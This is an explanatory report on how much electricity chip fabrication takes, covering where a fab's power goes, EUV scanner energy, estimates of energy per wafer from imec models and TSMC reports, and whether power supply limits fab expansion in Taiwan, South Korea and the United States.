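# The energy used to make chips, and whether power supply limits the growth of chip factories

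## What does it mean for chip production to be limited by power?

Making computer chips takes electricity, and so does running them. Chip factories, called fabs, build up circuits on silicon discs in more than a thousand steps. Many of the finished chips go into data centres, where those for artificial intelligence (AI) may run day and night. Companies are now building fabs and data centres as fast as they can. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced processors, had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*.

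Electricity is already a problem for data centres in some places. Ping Cheng, who chairs the power-equipment maker Delta Electronics, told investors in October 2026 that power shortages in the United States were slowing the construction of AI data centres (Tu, 2026, *Power shortages slow AI data-center builds as Delta expands HVDC, SOFC*). He also blamed a shortage of technicians who work on high-voltage equipment. If electricity is scarce for data centres, it may also be scarce for chip factories, and the growth of AI would then face power shortages both in making chips and in running them.

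In January 2026, an analyst asked C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, whether the company considers the power supply of data centres when it plans new capacity. "I worry about the electricity in Taiwan first," Wei replied, because he needs enough of it to expand (TSMC, 2026). TSMC uses about 9% of Taiwan's electricity (Saleem, 2026). Wei said cloud companies had told him that they started work on their own power supply five or six years earlier, and that their bottleneck was chips from TSMC. By this account, chip supply was limiting the growth of data centres, though Taiwan's electricity supply might later limit chip production.

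### How a chip is made

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Manufacturers melt silicon from sand, pull a cylindrical crystal out of the melt and slice it into wafers, as the Belgian research centre imec describes in *How are microchips made?*. A wafer is usually 300 mm across, which gives it an area of about 707 square centimetres.

The fab then builds circuits on the wafer in layers, repeating much the same cycle for each one. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), written for ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, describes this cycle. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive material, the resist. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, and its lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern onto the resist. Developing the resist washes part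 of it away. Gases or chemical baths then etch the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. For some layers, the fab also fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts. The fab then strips off the leftover resist, cleans the wafer and starts on the next film.

A mask layer is one patterned layer on the wafer. Chips have dozens of them, and the finest need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Each added layer uses more energy because the wafer has to go through the machines again. TSMC reports its energy use per wafer mask layer, so the energy for a whole wafer is that figure multiplied by the number of layers. If the energy per layer is the same, a wafer with 80 layers takes twice as much energy as one with 40.

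The number and fineness of the layers depend mostly on the node, which is a generation of chip-making process. TSMC calls its recent nodes N7, N5, N3 and N2, for 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, although these numbers have long not matched the size of any particular part of a transistor.

A finished wafer holds between a few dozen and thousands of copies of the same chip, called dies, according to Li. Testers check the dies, a saw cuts the wafer apart, and packaging plants mount the good dies on a base that connects them to the rest of a machine. The yield is the share of dies that work. For example, the wafer has enough area for 88 large dies of 8 square centimetres each, but only about 65 whole dies fit because its edge is round. If 52 of those work, the yield is 80%, and the energy used to make the wafer is divided among 52 dies instead of 65. In July, TSMC (2026) reported a yield close to 90%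 on A14, a node it plans to bring into volume production in 2028, but that figure was for a 256-megabit test memory. The yield for a big processor could be lower, because it has more area where a defect can land.

Front-end manufacturing covers everything up to the finished wafer, and the back end covers cutting, assembly and packaging. According to *Chip Production’s Ecological Footprint*, a study from the European think tank interface, the front end involves more than 1,000 steps and more than 50 types of equipment and takes three months or longer, while the back end takes a month or less. Some of the research it cites found the front end to be 4 to 13 times as energy-intensive as the back end. This range is hard to narrow because most companies publish one energy total for both.

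An accelerator is a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, together with its memory and package. The memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor. One accelerator therefore contains silicon from several wafers, often from fabs in different countries. Even the dies in a single HBM stack can come from different companies. *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists HBM base dies, which sit at the bottom of the stack, among the products of TSMC's N3 node, while memory makers produce the dies above them. A power shortage at a memory fab in South Korea could thus hold up accelerators whose processors come from Taiwan.

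### Energy and power

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and a fab can run short of one while it has enough of the other. A heater that draws 1 kilowatt (kW) for ten hours uses 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy. A fab that draws a steady 100 megawatts, or 100,000 kW, uses 876 million kWh in a year (100,000 kW × 8,760 hours). Its supplier needs 100 megawatts available at every hour, including the hottest afternoon of the summer, and enough fuel, wind or sunlight to generate 876 million kWh over the year.

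Electricity is also different from primary energy, which is the energy in the fuel that a power station burns. A gas plant that converts half of its fuel's energy burns 2 kWh of gas for every kWh of electricity it produces. If a wafer took 1,000 kWh of electricity from that plant, it took 2,000 kWh of primary energy. Both figures are correct, but they can seem to conflict if a reader doesn't notice that one measures electricity and the other measures fuel.

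Embodied energy is all the energy used to make a product, up to the factory gate. Operating energy is what the product uses while it runs, including its share of cooling. In an invented example, a phone and a server part each need 100 kWh to make. If the phone uses 5 kWh a year for four years, its operating energy is 20 kWh, a fifth of its embodied energy. If the server part draws half a kilowatt, including cooling, and never stops, it uses 4,380 kWh in its first year alone. In practice, interface reports a similar contrast in greenhouse gas emissions: manufacturing accounts for most of the emissions of battery-powered devices, and operation for most of those of data centres. Emissions are only a rough guide to energy, because they depend on which fuel generates the electricity, and fabs also release gases that have nothing to do with their power supply. Neither embodied nor operating energy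 includes disposal, which *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) counts as a separate stage.

### Three kinds of limit

Electricity limits chip production if supplying more of it, with nothing else changed, would lead to more chips. This could happen in three ways. A particular grid may lack the capacity or the lines when a fab needs them (a grid limit). A country may have too little electricity over the year, or its electricity may cost too much (a supply limit). Or energy may be the input that finally stops chip-making from growing, once every other input has expanded (a final limit). Evidence for one of these limits is often weak evidence for the others, and people who argue about whether power will hold back chip production do not always mean the same one.

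**The grid limit** depends on whether enough power can reach a fab's site by the time the fab needs it. Wei told analysts in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring up to full output. If the transmission line takes longer than that, the fab has to wait for it, however much electricity the country generates elsewhere. A shortage of generating capacity can also delay a fab. Suppose a grid has 10 gigawatts of dependable generating capacity and an expected peak demand of 9 gigawatts. Its reserve margin, the capacity above expected peak demand as a percentage of that demand, is 11%. A new group of fabs that adds half a gigawatt to peak demand cuts the margin to about 5%, and the operator may refuse to connect it until somebody builds another power station.

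The clearest sign of a grid limit would be a finished fab that has its tools and staff but stands idle until a substation opens. Another would be a company moving a project to a different site and giving power as the reason. A signed supply contract doesn't guarantee that power will arrive on time. South Korea's chip cluster at Yongin is expected to need 15 gigawatts, and the state utility KEPCO has signed agreements for 12 of them, but the opening dates of the lines and substations may still shift (황, 2026, *한전, 호남 반도체 산단 전력망 연내 6GW 확정 추진⋯용인도 내년 완료*).

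A late fab does not by itself show that power is the limit, because problems that more electricity would not solve can also delay fabs. Construction of Yongin's national complex began amid disputes over compensation, according to Ko (2026), in *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks*. In the United States, the cause may be a shortage of skilled workers, which Hsiao (2026), in *US chip factory buildout faces possible delays as labor shortage nears 157,000*, puts at nearly 157,000 by 2030.

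The actions of companies and officials on power are also ambiguous. *Samsung bolsters energy team as chip projects test power supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung has been recruiting current and former government energy officials for its in-house think tank. This suggests that its managers expect difficulties, but does not show that any fab has had them. Samsung and SK hynix also rejected a proposal from KEPCO that they prepay 25 trillion won ($18.6 billion) for electricity. The refusal could mean that neither company is desperate for power. *Samsung, SK Hynix rejection exposes South Korea’s chip-grid financing problem* (Lee, 2026) interprets it as a sign that it is still unsettled who should bear the financial risk of building the grid ahead of the fabs, in which case the lines could still come late.

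**The supply limit** applies to a whole country and depends on its fuel. Taiwan faced the possibility of such a limit in spring 2026, when conflict in the Middle East put deliveries of liquefied natural gas in doubt. TSMC told investors in April that it expected no near-term disruption to its operations and that the government had secured enough gas through at least May. If the gas had stopped coming, more power lines would not have helped. In South Korea, the government has turned to more nuclear power because electricity demand is outpacing renewable capacity (Nam, 2026, *Reliance on nuclear power clouds southwestern chip cluster plan*).

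A limit on power supply would show up as rationing, or as fabs running below capacity while customers waited for chips. Idle machines alone would not be enough evidence. Wei said in July 2026 that demand for many of TSMC's older processes was not that strong, so idle machines on those lines would probably be due to a lack of orders. Almost every large user of electricity complains about its price, so the useful test is whether the price changes what a company builds or where.

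The kind of electricity in short supply also matters. Yu (2026) writes in *Taiwan can power its AI chip boom* that an energy forum at the SEMICON Taiwan trade fair centred on whether the island will have enough electricity for the AI-driven expansion and whether that electricity will be renewable. A fab that could get all the gas-fired power it wanted, but no more wind or solar, could still make chips, though it might miss its owner's climate targets.

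**The final limit** is whatever would stop growth if builders, toolmakers, packaging plants and training colleges could all expand as fast as anyone liked. Energy is an obvious candidate, but for now this is a thought experiment. We can learn little about it from fab delays in 2026, because other inputs run out sooner. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. On the same call, TSMC's finance chief said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion, but he was talking about its arrangements with tool suppliers, so his remark is weak evidence about electricity. We could observe energy acting as the final limit only if fabs in many countries had idle tools, trained staff and full order books but could not buy more electricity at any price. Without that, the evidence has to come from calculating how much energy it takes to make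 a wafer, how many accelerators the wafer yields, and how much energy those accelerators use once they run.

Fabs and data centres also compete for some of the same fuel, turbines and transformers. In a general shortage, the data centres might run out of power first. Buyers who couldn't power their accelerators would stop ordering them, and fabs would slow down even if they had enough power themselves. The signs would be cancelled orders and accelerators piling up in warehouses. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports that TSMC said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply after it had allowed for its customers' finances, construction and electricity. It had sent a team to the United States to check the power supply there, and it expected chips to be scarcer still in 2027. TSMC has reason to sound confident in front of investors, but it is also spending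 $60 billion to $64 billion this year on the assumption that it is right.

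## Where does the electricity in a chip factory go?

A little more than half of a fab's electricity runs the machines that process wafers, which chipmakers call tools. The rest keeps those tools cool and clean and supplies them with air, water and gas. interface's *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, a database covering 29 chipmakers, attributes about 56% of energy use to the tools and about 44% to the support systems. Estimates from imec's computer model of a fab are similar. Gallagher's *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing* reports that 40–50% of the electricity for each wafer goes to something other than the process itself.

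These shares depend on how equipment is classified. The database counts vacuum pumps and gas treatment as support systems, although many of them serve a single tool. SEMI, the industry's trade association, groups them with the tools and concludes that together they use the vast majority of a fab's electricity. In an older study, EPRI, a research institute for the American power industry, found that tools used over 40%, chillers about 25% and the units that recirculate cleanroom air about 11%. The database's 56% includes some fuel, but probably not much. Purchased electricity made up 92.8% of TSMC's energy use, and natural gas nearly all the rest, according to the company's *2025 Sustainability Report*.

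### What the power is for

Many tools use plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost electrons. An etching tool lets a little gas into a chamber and applies a strong electric field, which breaks the gas into reactive particles and drives them into the exposed film. Some deposition tools also use plasma, while others heat the wafer until gases react on its surface. Electricity powers the fields and the heaters. EPRI found that deposition, etching, heat treatment and lithography all used significant amounts of electricity. More recent breakdowns tend to cover emissions rather than electricity. imec (2023) attributed 45% of a 3 nm wafer's emissions from process gases and purchased energy to lithography and etching. The share of electricity used by these two steps could be quite different, because some etching gases are greenhouse gases.

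Most of these chambers need a vacuum. A typical fab has thousands of vacuum pumps, according to *3 ways to reduce power consumption in semiconductor manufacturing* by Edwards, which makes them. The pumps draw out leftover gases, some toxic or flammable, and scrubbers break these down before they leave the building. TSMC keeps its electric scrubbers at 700 to 1,000 °C, ready for use. Each has a backup, which traditionally stayed just as hot in case the first failed.

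Cleanroom fans recirculate air through filters because a single particle can ruin a die. The air system also keeps temperature and humidity steady, and it filters and cools fresh air to replace what the exhaust removes. The fab rinses wafers with ultrapure water after chemical baths and polishing. Making this water takes electricity to pump ordinary water through a series of membranes and filters.

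Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat inside the building, which chillers remove by cooling water that circulates through the fab. In EPRI's figures, the chillers used 25% of the fab's electricity, or 1 kWh for every 3 kWh that the rest of the fab used. Saving 1 kWh in a tool could therefore save up to a third of a kWh in the chillers as well.

### How an EUV scanner uses a megawatt

The EUV scanner, the lithography machine for the finest layers, draws far more power than older lithography machines. Most of that power goes into making light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (Polek, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how a first laser pulse spreads the tin out and a stronger second pulse heats it into a plasma. Tin atoms that have lost 8 to 14 electrons then give off EUV light.

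The laser wastes most of its electricity. *40% boost in extreme ultraviolet conversion efficiency via simultaneous dual-beam 2-µm laser* (Nagahama, Nishimiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the carbon dioxide lasers in today's scanners are about 3% efficient and use close to 1 megawatt (MW). ASML slides from about 2018 show a 40-kilowatt laser beam, of which the tin turned 6% into EUV light. A little over 250 watts of that light was available to the scanner's optics.

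Glass and air absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a near-vacuum and bounce off mirrors, each of which absorbs about a third of the light that hits it. Shintake's *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) describes four mirrors that direct the light onto the mask and six that project the pattern onto the wafer. If each reflects 65%, the ten together pass on 1.3% of the light (0.65¹⁰). Even less reaches the wafer, partly because the mask is also a mirror and its pattern absorbs light. Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) gives requirements of 200 watts from the source and about 0.55 watts at the wafer, which means about 0.3% of the light gets through.

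Combining these figures gives a rough picture of a scanner from around 2018:

| Stage | Power in watts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the laser | about 1,000,000 | Nagahama and colleagues |
| Laser light | 40,000 | ASML |
| EUV light from the tin | 2,400 | 6% of the laser light |
| EUV light entering the optics | 250 | ASML |
| EUV light reaching the wafer | 0.7 | about 0.3% of the light entering the optics |

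Less than a millionth of the electricity arrives at the wafer as useful light.

The megawatt in the table covers only the power used to make the light, which *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026) distinguishes from the power used by the whole machine. The best current figure for the whole machine comes from its manufacturer, ASML. Its *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* states that the NXE:3800E used 5.5 kWh per wafer pass (one trip through the scanner) in 2025, down from 5.9 kWh in 2024 but above a target of 5.1 kWh. ASML (2023) planned for this model to handle at least 220 wafers an hour. At that speed it would draw about 1.2 MW (5.5 kWh × 220), or 10.6 million kWh a year if it ran without a break.

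The next type of scanner, which prints finer lines with larger mirrors, may need somewhat more electricity. Nagahama and colleagues give a maximum of 33,600 kWh a day, or 1.4 MW, but their figure comes from a 2022 news article, so it is probably an early estimate.

Even so, EUV accounts for only about 10% of a fab's electricity, according to Bits&Chips' *Shining brighter*. In a fab that draws 100 MW, that would be about 10 MW, enough to run about eight scanners.

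### Does EUV use more energy than what it replaced?

Older scanners use light at 193 nanometres. In 2020, imec compared them with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners and noted that an EUV scanner draws roughly ten times as much power and handles fewer wafers an hour. But the older scanners can't print the finest lines directly, so a fab that uses them has to deposit and etch extra films around each printed line to turn it into two or four thinner ones. EUV can print the same pattern in one exposure, which saves the electricity those extra steps would use.

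imec calculated when the two methods break even for the densest metal wiring on a chip. If the EUV scanner handled 110 wafers an hour, it used about as much electricity as 193-nanometre light with fourfold patterning. A slower scanner would use more, because its power draw would be divided among fewer wafers.

The NXE:3800E is about twice as fast as that. If the scanner in imec's model drew 1 MW, the break-even point was about 9 kWh per pass (1,000 kW ÷ 110), well above the 5.5 kWh that ASML now reports. EUV therefore probably saves energy on these layers. imec (2025) also found that switching to EUV significantly lowered the energy needed to make a whole N7 wafer.

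The advantage could shrink at newer nodes. Smaller features need a higher dose of light to print reliably, as Polek and colleagues point out, and a higher dose slows the scanner. The finest layers also need more than one EUV exposure. But better resists can lower the dose, and imec cut it by 18% for one N5-type pattern without making the lines noticeably rougher.

### Why a fab needs constant power

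A fab draws nearly the same power at night as during the day. Its tools are so expensive that the owner wants them working around the clock. Even if the tools stopped, much of the load would continue because the air, cooling, vacuum and gas-treatment systems have to keep running. If the fans stopped, particles would settle in the cleanroom, and if the pumps stopped, the fab would have to restore the vacuum in every chamber before restarting.

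Some of this constant power use comes from habit. Applied Materials' *Leading chipmakers aim to make new fabs more sustainable* explains that the equipment on the floor below the cleanroom used to run at full power even while the tools above it were idle for maintenance. The company sells software that lowers this equipment's power use. The software and other suppliers' work together save 13.4 million kWh a year at one TSMC fab, an average of 1.5 MW.

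Fabs are also very sensitive to power interruptions. A drop in voltage that lasts only 10–20 milliseconds, about one cycle of the alternating current, can disrupt tools, according to Schneider Electric's *Why is power quality so critical in semiconductor fabs* (2026). Schneider sells protective equipment, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but a brief outage can waste far more energy than the fab fails to receive. A 100 MW fab that lost all its power for 20 milliseconds would go without only about half a kWh (100,000 kW × 0.02 seconds ÷ 3,600). But a tool could shut down mid-step and ruin the wafer inside it, and an advanced wafer near the end of its three months in the fab may already have used more than 1,000 kWh. Hundreds of tools could be holding wafers at that moment, and engineers would have to restart and check every tool that tripped.

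Intel connects all its fabs to batteries and emergency generators, which keep critical systems running if the grid fails. Keeping a whole fab running is much harder, because a 100 MW fab would need 1.2 million kWh of storage to get through a 12-hour night.

Wind and solar power are hard to use as a fab's only supply. TSMC has signed contracts for 7.3 gigawatts of renewable capacity, which should eventually produce 15.8 billion kWh a year, an average of 1.8 gigawatts, or about a quarter of the capacity. At the same ratio, a 100 MW fab would need about 400 MW of wind and solar to match its consumption over a year. On a calm night, the fab would still depend on storage or other power stations.

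Some computing is more flexible than chipmaking. A company training an AI model can save its progress and pause for an hour, or move the work to a data centre where power is plentiful. A fab can't pause a wafer halfway through an etch or quickly move it to a fab in another country. A grid operator short of power on a hot day would therefore do less damage by asking for a pause in training than by cutting off a fab. This doesn't apply to all data centres, because many have to respond to users immediately. Owners of expensive accelerators also don't like to leave them idle.

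### How much waste is left?

Even TSMC, the leading chipmaker, still has plenty of waste to remove. It carried out 2,141 energy-saving measures in 2025 and expects them to save about 900 million kWh a year. That is an average of 103 MW, about as much as one large fab draws.

One simple measure, replacing yellow lamps with LEDs, saved nearly 60 million kWh. TSMC also stopped keeping its backup scrubbers hot while the main ones are working, and says this saved 85 million kWh. TSMC's table lists only 52 million kWh for all standby savings in 2025, so the larger figure may include earlier years. Ordering new tools with more efficient parts and settings saved 460 million kWh, more than half of the total. These tools still add to TSMC's electricity use, but less than they otherwise would.

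A cut in peak power can be much larger than the resulting cut in energy use. TSMC's programme for EUV scanners cut their peak power by 44% without reducing production capacity, but it saved at most 8% of a scanner's energy over the year. The scanners may spend only part of their time in the power-saving state. A 44% cut in power would save 8% of the energy if it applied about 18% of the time (8 ÷ 44). TSMC projects total savings of 190 million kWh by 2030, which is less than 1% of the electricity it used in 2025 alone.

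Chip factories could also recover some energy from the hydrogen that keeps the light source clean. Each scanner uses more than 400 litres a minute, according to TSMC, which has been developing fuel cells to turn the used gas into electricity. At 400 litres a minute, the hydrogen carries energy at a rate of about 72 kW (24 cubic metres an hour × 3 kWh per cubic metre). At the 52% efficiency TSMC has achieved, a fuel cell could return about 38 kW, or 3% of the power the scanner draws.

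Larger improvements to EUV are possible. Shintake proposes a scanner with four mirrors instead of ten, which would cut the power for making light from about 1 MW to 80 kW, but its finest lines would be 16 to 24 nanometres wide, while today's standard EUV scanners can print 13-nanometre lines. Nagahama and colleagues are working on solid-state lasers that turn 10–15% of their electricity into light, but the most powerful one they cite produces only 270 watts, far below what a production scanner needs. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory leads a project that could make the light source about ten times as efficient. Since EUV uses only a tenth of a fab's electricity, even a tenfold gain would save about 9% of the fab's total.

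The remaining savings are spread over thousands of pumps, fans, chillers and process steps. McKinsey (2013) estimated that fabs could cut their energy costs by 20–30%, half of it just by managing the plant better. TSMC reports a cumulative saving of 16% from 2016 to 2025. Gallagher's example of a remaining saving comes from imec, which replaced a repeated cleaning cycle with a single step. Similar improvements in a tenth of all wet cleaning steps could save about 6 million kWh a year in a fab that makes a million wafers.

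Fabs also become more efficient as a node matures. TSMC's N3 node yielded 1.5 times as many mask layers per kWh in its second year of volume production as in its first. N5 has reached at most 1.8 times its first-year level, short of TSMC's goal of doubling efficiency after five years.

Part of this improvement may come from filling the fab. Suppose a full fab uses 56% of its electricity for tools and 44% for support systems. When it is half full, the tools use half as much, but the support systems use as much as before. The fab then needs 72% of its full load to make 50% of the wafers, or 1.44 times as much electricity per wafer. Going from half full to full would bring most of the gain that TSMC reports for N3 without any improvement to the machines, but a fab that is already full can't save any more this way.

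Efficiency gains can offset some of the extra electricity that each new node needs per wafer, but at TSMC they have not kept up with growth. The company's electricity use rose 13%, from about 25.6 billion kWh in 2024 to 28.8 billion in 2025. That increase equals about 370 MW of continuous power, while new efficiency measures that year saved 103 MW. TSMC's new target is to save 1.5% a year.

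## How much energy does it take to make one wafer?

A wafer on one of the newest nodes takes roughly 2,000 to 2,800 kWh of electricity. This is an estimate because chipmakers report electricity use for the whole company, not for each node (Rolin of imec, *The environmental impact of IC chip manufacturing*, 2025).

Researchers estimate the energy used per wafer in two ways. The bottom-up method adds up the electricity used in every process step. It can be used to compare nodes, but it describes a modelled fab, not a real one. The top-down method divides a company's electricity use by the number of wafers or mask layers it makes. It is based on real meter readings, but it combines old nodes with new ones and fabs running at full capacity with those running well below it.

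### Adding up the steps

For each step, imec multiplies the average power a tool draws by the time it spends on a wafer. For example, a tool that draws 20 kW and takes three minutes per wafer adds 1 kWh. The data come from imec's 300 mm fab and from equipment suppliers. In 2020, imec calculated that electricity per wafer rises 3.46-fold from the 28 nm node to the 2 nm node. It attributed the rise to the growing number of steps, some of which are needed because newer chips have more layers of metal wiring.

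imec has since built a fuller model of a fab, imec.netzero, which also counts the support systems. Some of Rolin's results are for a fab that can process 60,000 wafers a month, keeps its tools busy 70% of the time and loses 10% of its wafers along the way. The model leaves out the energy needed to make the tools and construct the building. It also can't reproduce any one company's recipes, and imec warns that its modelled technologies don't represent those of a specific manufacturer.

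### Turning carbon into energy

imec publishes many of its results as kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. To get from there to electricity, we have to remove the emissions that don't come from electricity and then divide the rest by the emissions from one kWh.

Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin, in *Climate-aware semiconductor manufacturing and what that means to lithography*, give the numbers for an N3 wafer. It causes 1,420 kg of CO2e, of which electricity accounts for 72%, and each kWh causes 0.509 kg:

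- 1,420 kg × 0.72 = 1,022 kg from electricity
- 1,022 kg ÷ 0.509 kg per kWh = about 2,010 kWh

Materials, waste and gases that escape from the fab account for 28% of the 1,420 kg, so dividing the whole amount by 0.509 would give 2,790 kWh, nearly 40% too much. Some of those gases are extremely potent. Over 100 years, 1 kg of sulphur hexafluoride causes as much warming as 25,200 kg of carbon dioxide, according to Rolin. Counting that as emissions from electricity would add almost 50,000 kWh to the estimate of the fab's consumption.

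The same researchers also give a figure for a fab that doesn't treat its waste gases. An N3 wafer made there causes 1,941 kg of CO2e, but only 53% of that, or 1,029 kg, comes from electricity. This corresponds to about 2,020 kWh, almost the same electricity use as before, so the extra emissions come from the untreated gases.

The emissions per kWh also have to match the grid that supplied the fab. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Embodied Carbon Accounting through Spatial-Temporal Embodied Carbon Models*, calculated hourly emissions for a processor made in Ireland around the time of Storm Malik. As the storm arrived and wind turbines supplied more of the country's power, emissions fell by 30%, from 1,277 to 894 grams per square centimetre, even though the chip took the same amount of energy to make.

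The conversion from emissions to electricity use is not exact. On the French grid, which emits 0.052 kg of CO2e per kWh, making the N3 wafer causes 522 kg of CO2e. About 23% of that comes from electricity, which gives 2,300 kWh, 15% more than the same calculation gives for the average grid. Rounding is too small to explain the difference.

The 2,010 kWh figure for N3 may also be too high. In Rolin's breakdown of a 28 nm wafer, electricity used inside the fab causes about 457 kg of CO2e (including some leaked coolant), and power-line losses add another 101 kg, or 22%. If the N3 figure includes losses in the same proportion, the fab itself used only about 1,640 kWh. Gallagher's chart from November 2025 also points to a lower number. It shows electricity per wafer for nodes from N28 to A14, including N2, on an axis that ends at 2,000 kWh.

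The chart also suggests a gentler rise than imec found in 2020. At 0.5 kg per kWh, Rolin's 457 kg corresponds to about 910 kWh for a 28 nm wafer. If an N2 wafer takes at most 2,000 kWh, the increase is at most 2.2-fold. This comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different versions of the model. The rise may be gentler because the 2020 calculation added up process steps, while the newer one also includes support systems, whose electricity use may grow more slowly from node to node.

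Many other estimates rely on imec's data, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. Zhang and colleagues took their electricity figures from imec's 2020 paper, using 2.75 kWh per square centimetre for both 5 nm and 3 nm, or about 1,940 kWh per wafer (2.75 × 707). *Architecture Carbon Tool v3* (Lee, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Meta that also draws on imec.netzero and is meant only for quick, rough estimates.

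### Dividing electricity by output

Top-down estimates rely on company reports. *Environmental performance and trends of the world's semiconductor foundry industry* (Ruberti, 2024) uses these reports to study a large sample of contract chipmakers. TSMC's report is the most useful for advanced wafers.

TSMC used 34.7 kWh per wafer mask layer in 2025. It converts smaller wafers into their 300 mm equivalent, and it leaves out natural gas, which would add about 8%. Dividing the company's electricity by this figure shows roughly how many layers it made:

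| Year | Electricity (billion kWh) | kWh per mask layer | Implied layers (millions) | kWh for an 80-layer wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18.1 | 25.9 | 698 | 2,070 |
| 2022 | 21.1 | 27.7 | 761 | 2,220 |
| 2023 | 23.2 | 40.5 | 573 | 3,240 |
| 2024 | 25.6 | 37.1 | 689 | 2,970 |
| 2025 | 28.8 | 34.7 | 829 | 2,780 |

TSMC's emissions data support the odd-looking jump in 2023. The company reported 10.19 million tonnes of CO2e from electricity that year, or 0.0178 tonnes per layer, which implies 572 million layers. Dividing 23.2 billion kWh by that number gives about 40.6 kWh per layer.

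In 2023, TSMC used 10% more electricity to make about 25% fewer layers. Fabs use more electricity per wafer when less of their capacity is in use, so an 80-layer wafer made with the same process steps would have taken 2,070 kWh in 2021 and 3,240 kWh in 2023.

The figure of 80 layers is an assumed round number for an advanced node. At the 2025 rate, a wafer with 70 layers would take 2,430 kWh and one with 90 would take 3,120 kWh.

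A cruder calculation divides TSMC's electricity use by the number of wafers it could make. In 2024, TSMC used 25.6 billion kWh and had capacity for about 16 million wafers, or 1,600 kWh per wafer. At that year's rate per layer, an 80-layer wafer would have taken nearly twice as much. Most of the gap arises because TSMC still makes many chips on older, simpler nodes, so the 689 million layers average only 43 per wafer when spread over 16 million wafers.

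Capacity is also larger than output. If the fabs had run at 80% of capacity, TSMC would have made 12.8 million wafers, averaging 54 layers and 2,000 kWh each. Dividing electricity use by capacity can therefore understate the energy used per wafer.

Unfinished fabs raise TSMC's average electricity use per wafer, because a new fab has to run its cleanroom while engineers install and test the tools, well before it produces many wafers. TSMC's total also covers its research centre, which uses power without producing wafers for sale.

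These extra loads probably explain much of the difference between TSMC's 2,780 kWh and imec's 2,010 kWh. For 80 layers, imec's figure works out to 25 kWh per layer, close to what TSMC reported in 2021 during the worldwide chip shortage, when fabs were busy.

TSMC's average could still be wrong for advanced wafers if their layers take more energy than layers on older wafers. Rolin's results suggest this error is modest. He found that emissions per mask layer and square centimetre stay fairly stable from node to node, and electricity causes most of those emissions.

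TSMC's carbon footprints are harder to reconcile with imec's model. For wafers at 10 nm and below, the company has reported between 1,702 and 5,793 kg of CO2e per wafer, counting from raw material extraction onward. Even the lowest figure is above imec's 1,420 kg. We can't convert these footprints into kWh without knowing how much of the emissions came from electricity. The footprint for nodes at 7 nm and below fell by 46.5% between 2023 and 2025, while electricity use per layer across the company fell by only 14%. The high early figures suggest that real production on a new node can be much more wasteful than a modelled fab running steadily.

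### What earlier studies found

For years, researchers who needed data on chips often used life-cycle work that Boyd published in 2009. It covered memory chips and processors, but its lists of materials were for 57 nm and 130 nm nodes, according to Nagapurkar and Das in *Economic and Embodied Energy Analysis of Integrated Circuit Manufacturing Processes*. Like a 2002 microchip study, Boyd's work estimated some of the energy from economic data. This method applies an industry's average energy use to purchases from that industry, so it covers many suppliers but gives little detail about any particular process.

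Kline and colleagues then modelled the manufacturing steps themselves, leaving out the energy needed to make the materials. In 2017, they reported that manufacturing energy had risen by nearly 60% from 130 nm to 32 nm, and in 2018 that it had almost doubled by 7 nm.

Nagapurkar and Das's study of memory and logic chips at around 20 nm, which included materials, found that they took 9 to 38 megajoules (MJ) of primary energy per square centimetre. Since 1 kWh is 3.6 MJ, this equals about 1,770 to 7,460 kWh per wafer. That is far higher than imec's figure for a much newer node, partly because it is primary energy, and only about 75% of it was for energy used on site. If all of that was electricity, and power stations turned 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, the fab used about 530 to 2,240 kWh per wafer.

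The electricity figures start by assuming 15 kWh per photomask for the process tools and 12.27 kWh for everything else. The total, 27.3 kWh, is very close to TSMC's figures per layer for 2021 and 2022. The inputs came from earlier publications, so the total is a useful cross-check but not a new measurement.

The study included only the 25 materials that cost the most, out of about 235, so it may have left out cheap materials that take a lot of energy to make. The results have an estimated standard deviation of about 35%, but this figure depends heavily on the uncertainty the researchers chose for the inputs.

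*The Environmental Footprint of IC Production* (Pirson, Delhaye and colleagues, 2023) reviews the literature. Gallagher and colleagues cite it for a sevenfold spread in estimates of climate impact and argue that nobody can draw conclusions from data this inconsistent. They had a reason to stress the problem, because they were presenting imec's model as the remedy. Still, such a wide spread is unsurprising when some studies count only the fab and others include its suppliers.

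### More per wafer, less per transistor

In almost all of these studies, a wafer takes more energy to make at more advanced nodes. But those wafers also hold more transistors, so the energy per transistor can fall. For example, if a new node doubles the number of transistors on a wafer and takes 30% more energy per wafer, each transistor takes 35% less energy (1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65).

When transistors shrink more slowly, the energy used to make each one can stop falling. If the next node fits in only 20% more transistors and the wafer takes 20% more energy, each transistor takes as much energy as before. In imec's 2020 results, the energy per transistor fell from node to node but levelled off at 3 nm and 2 nm.

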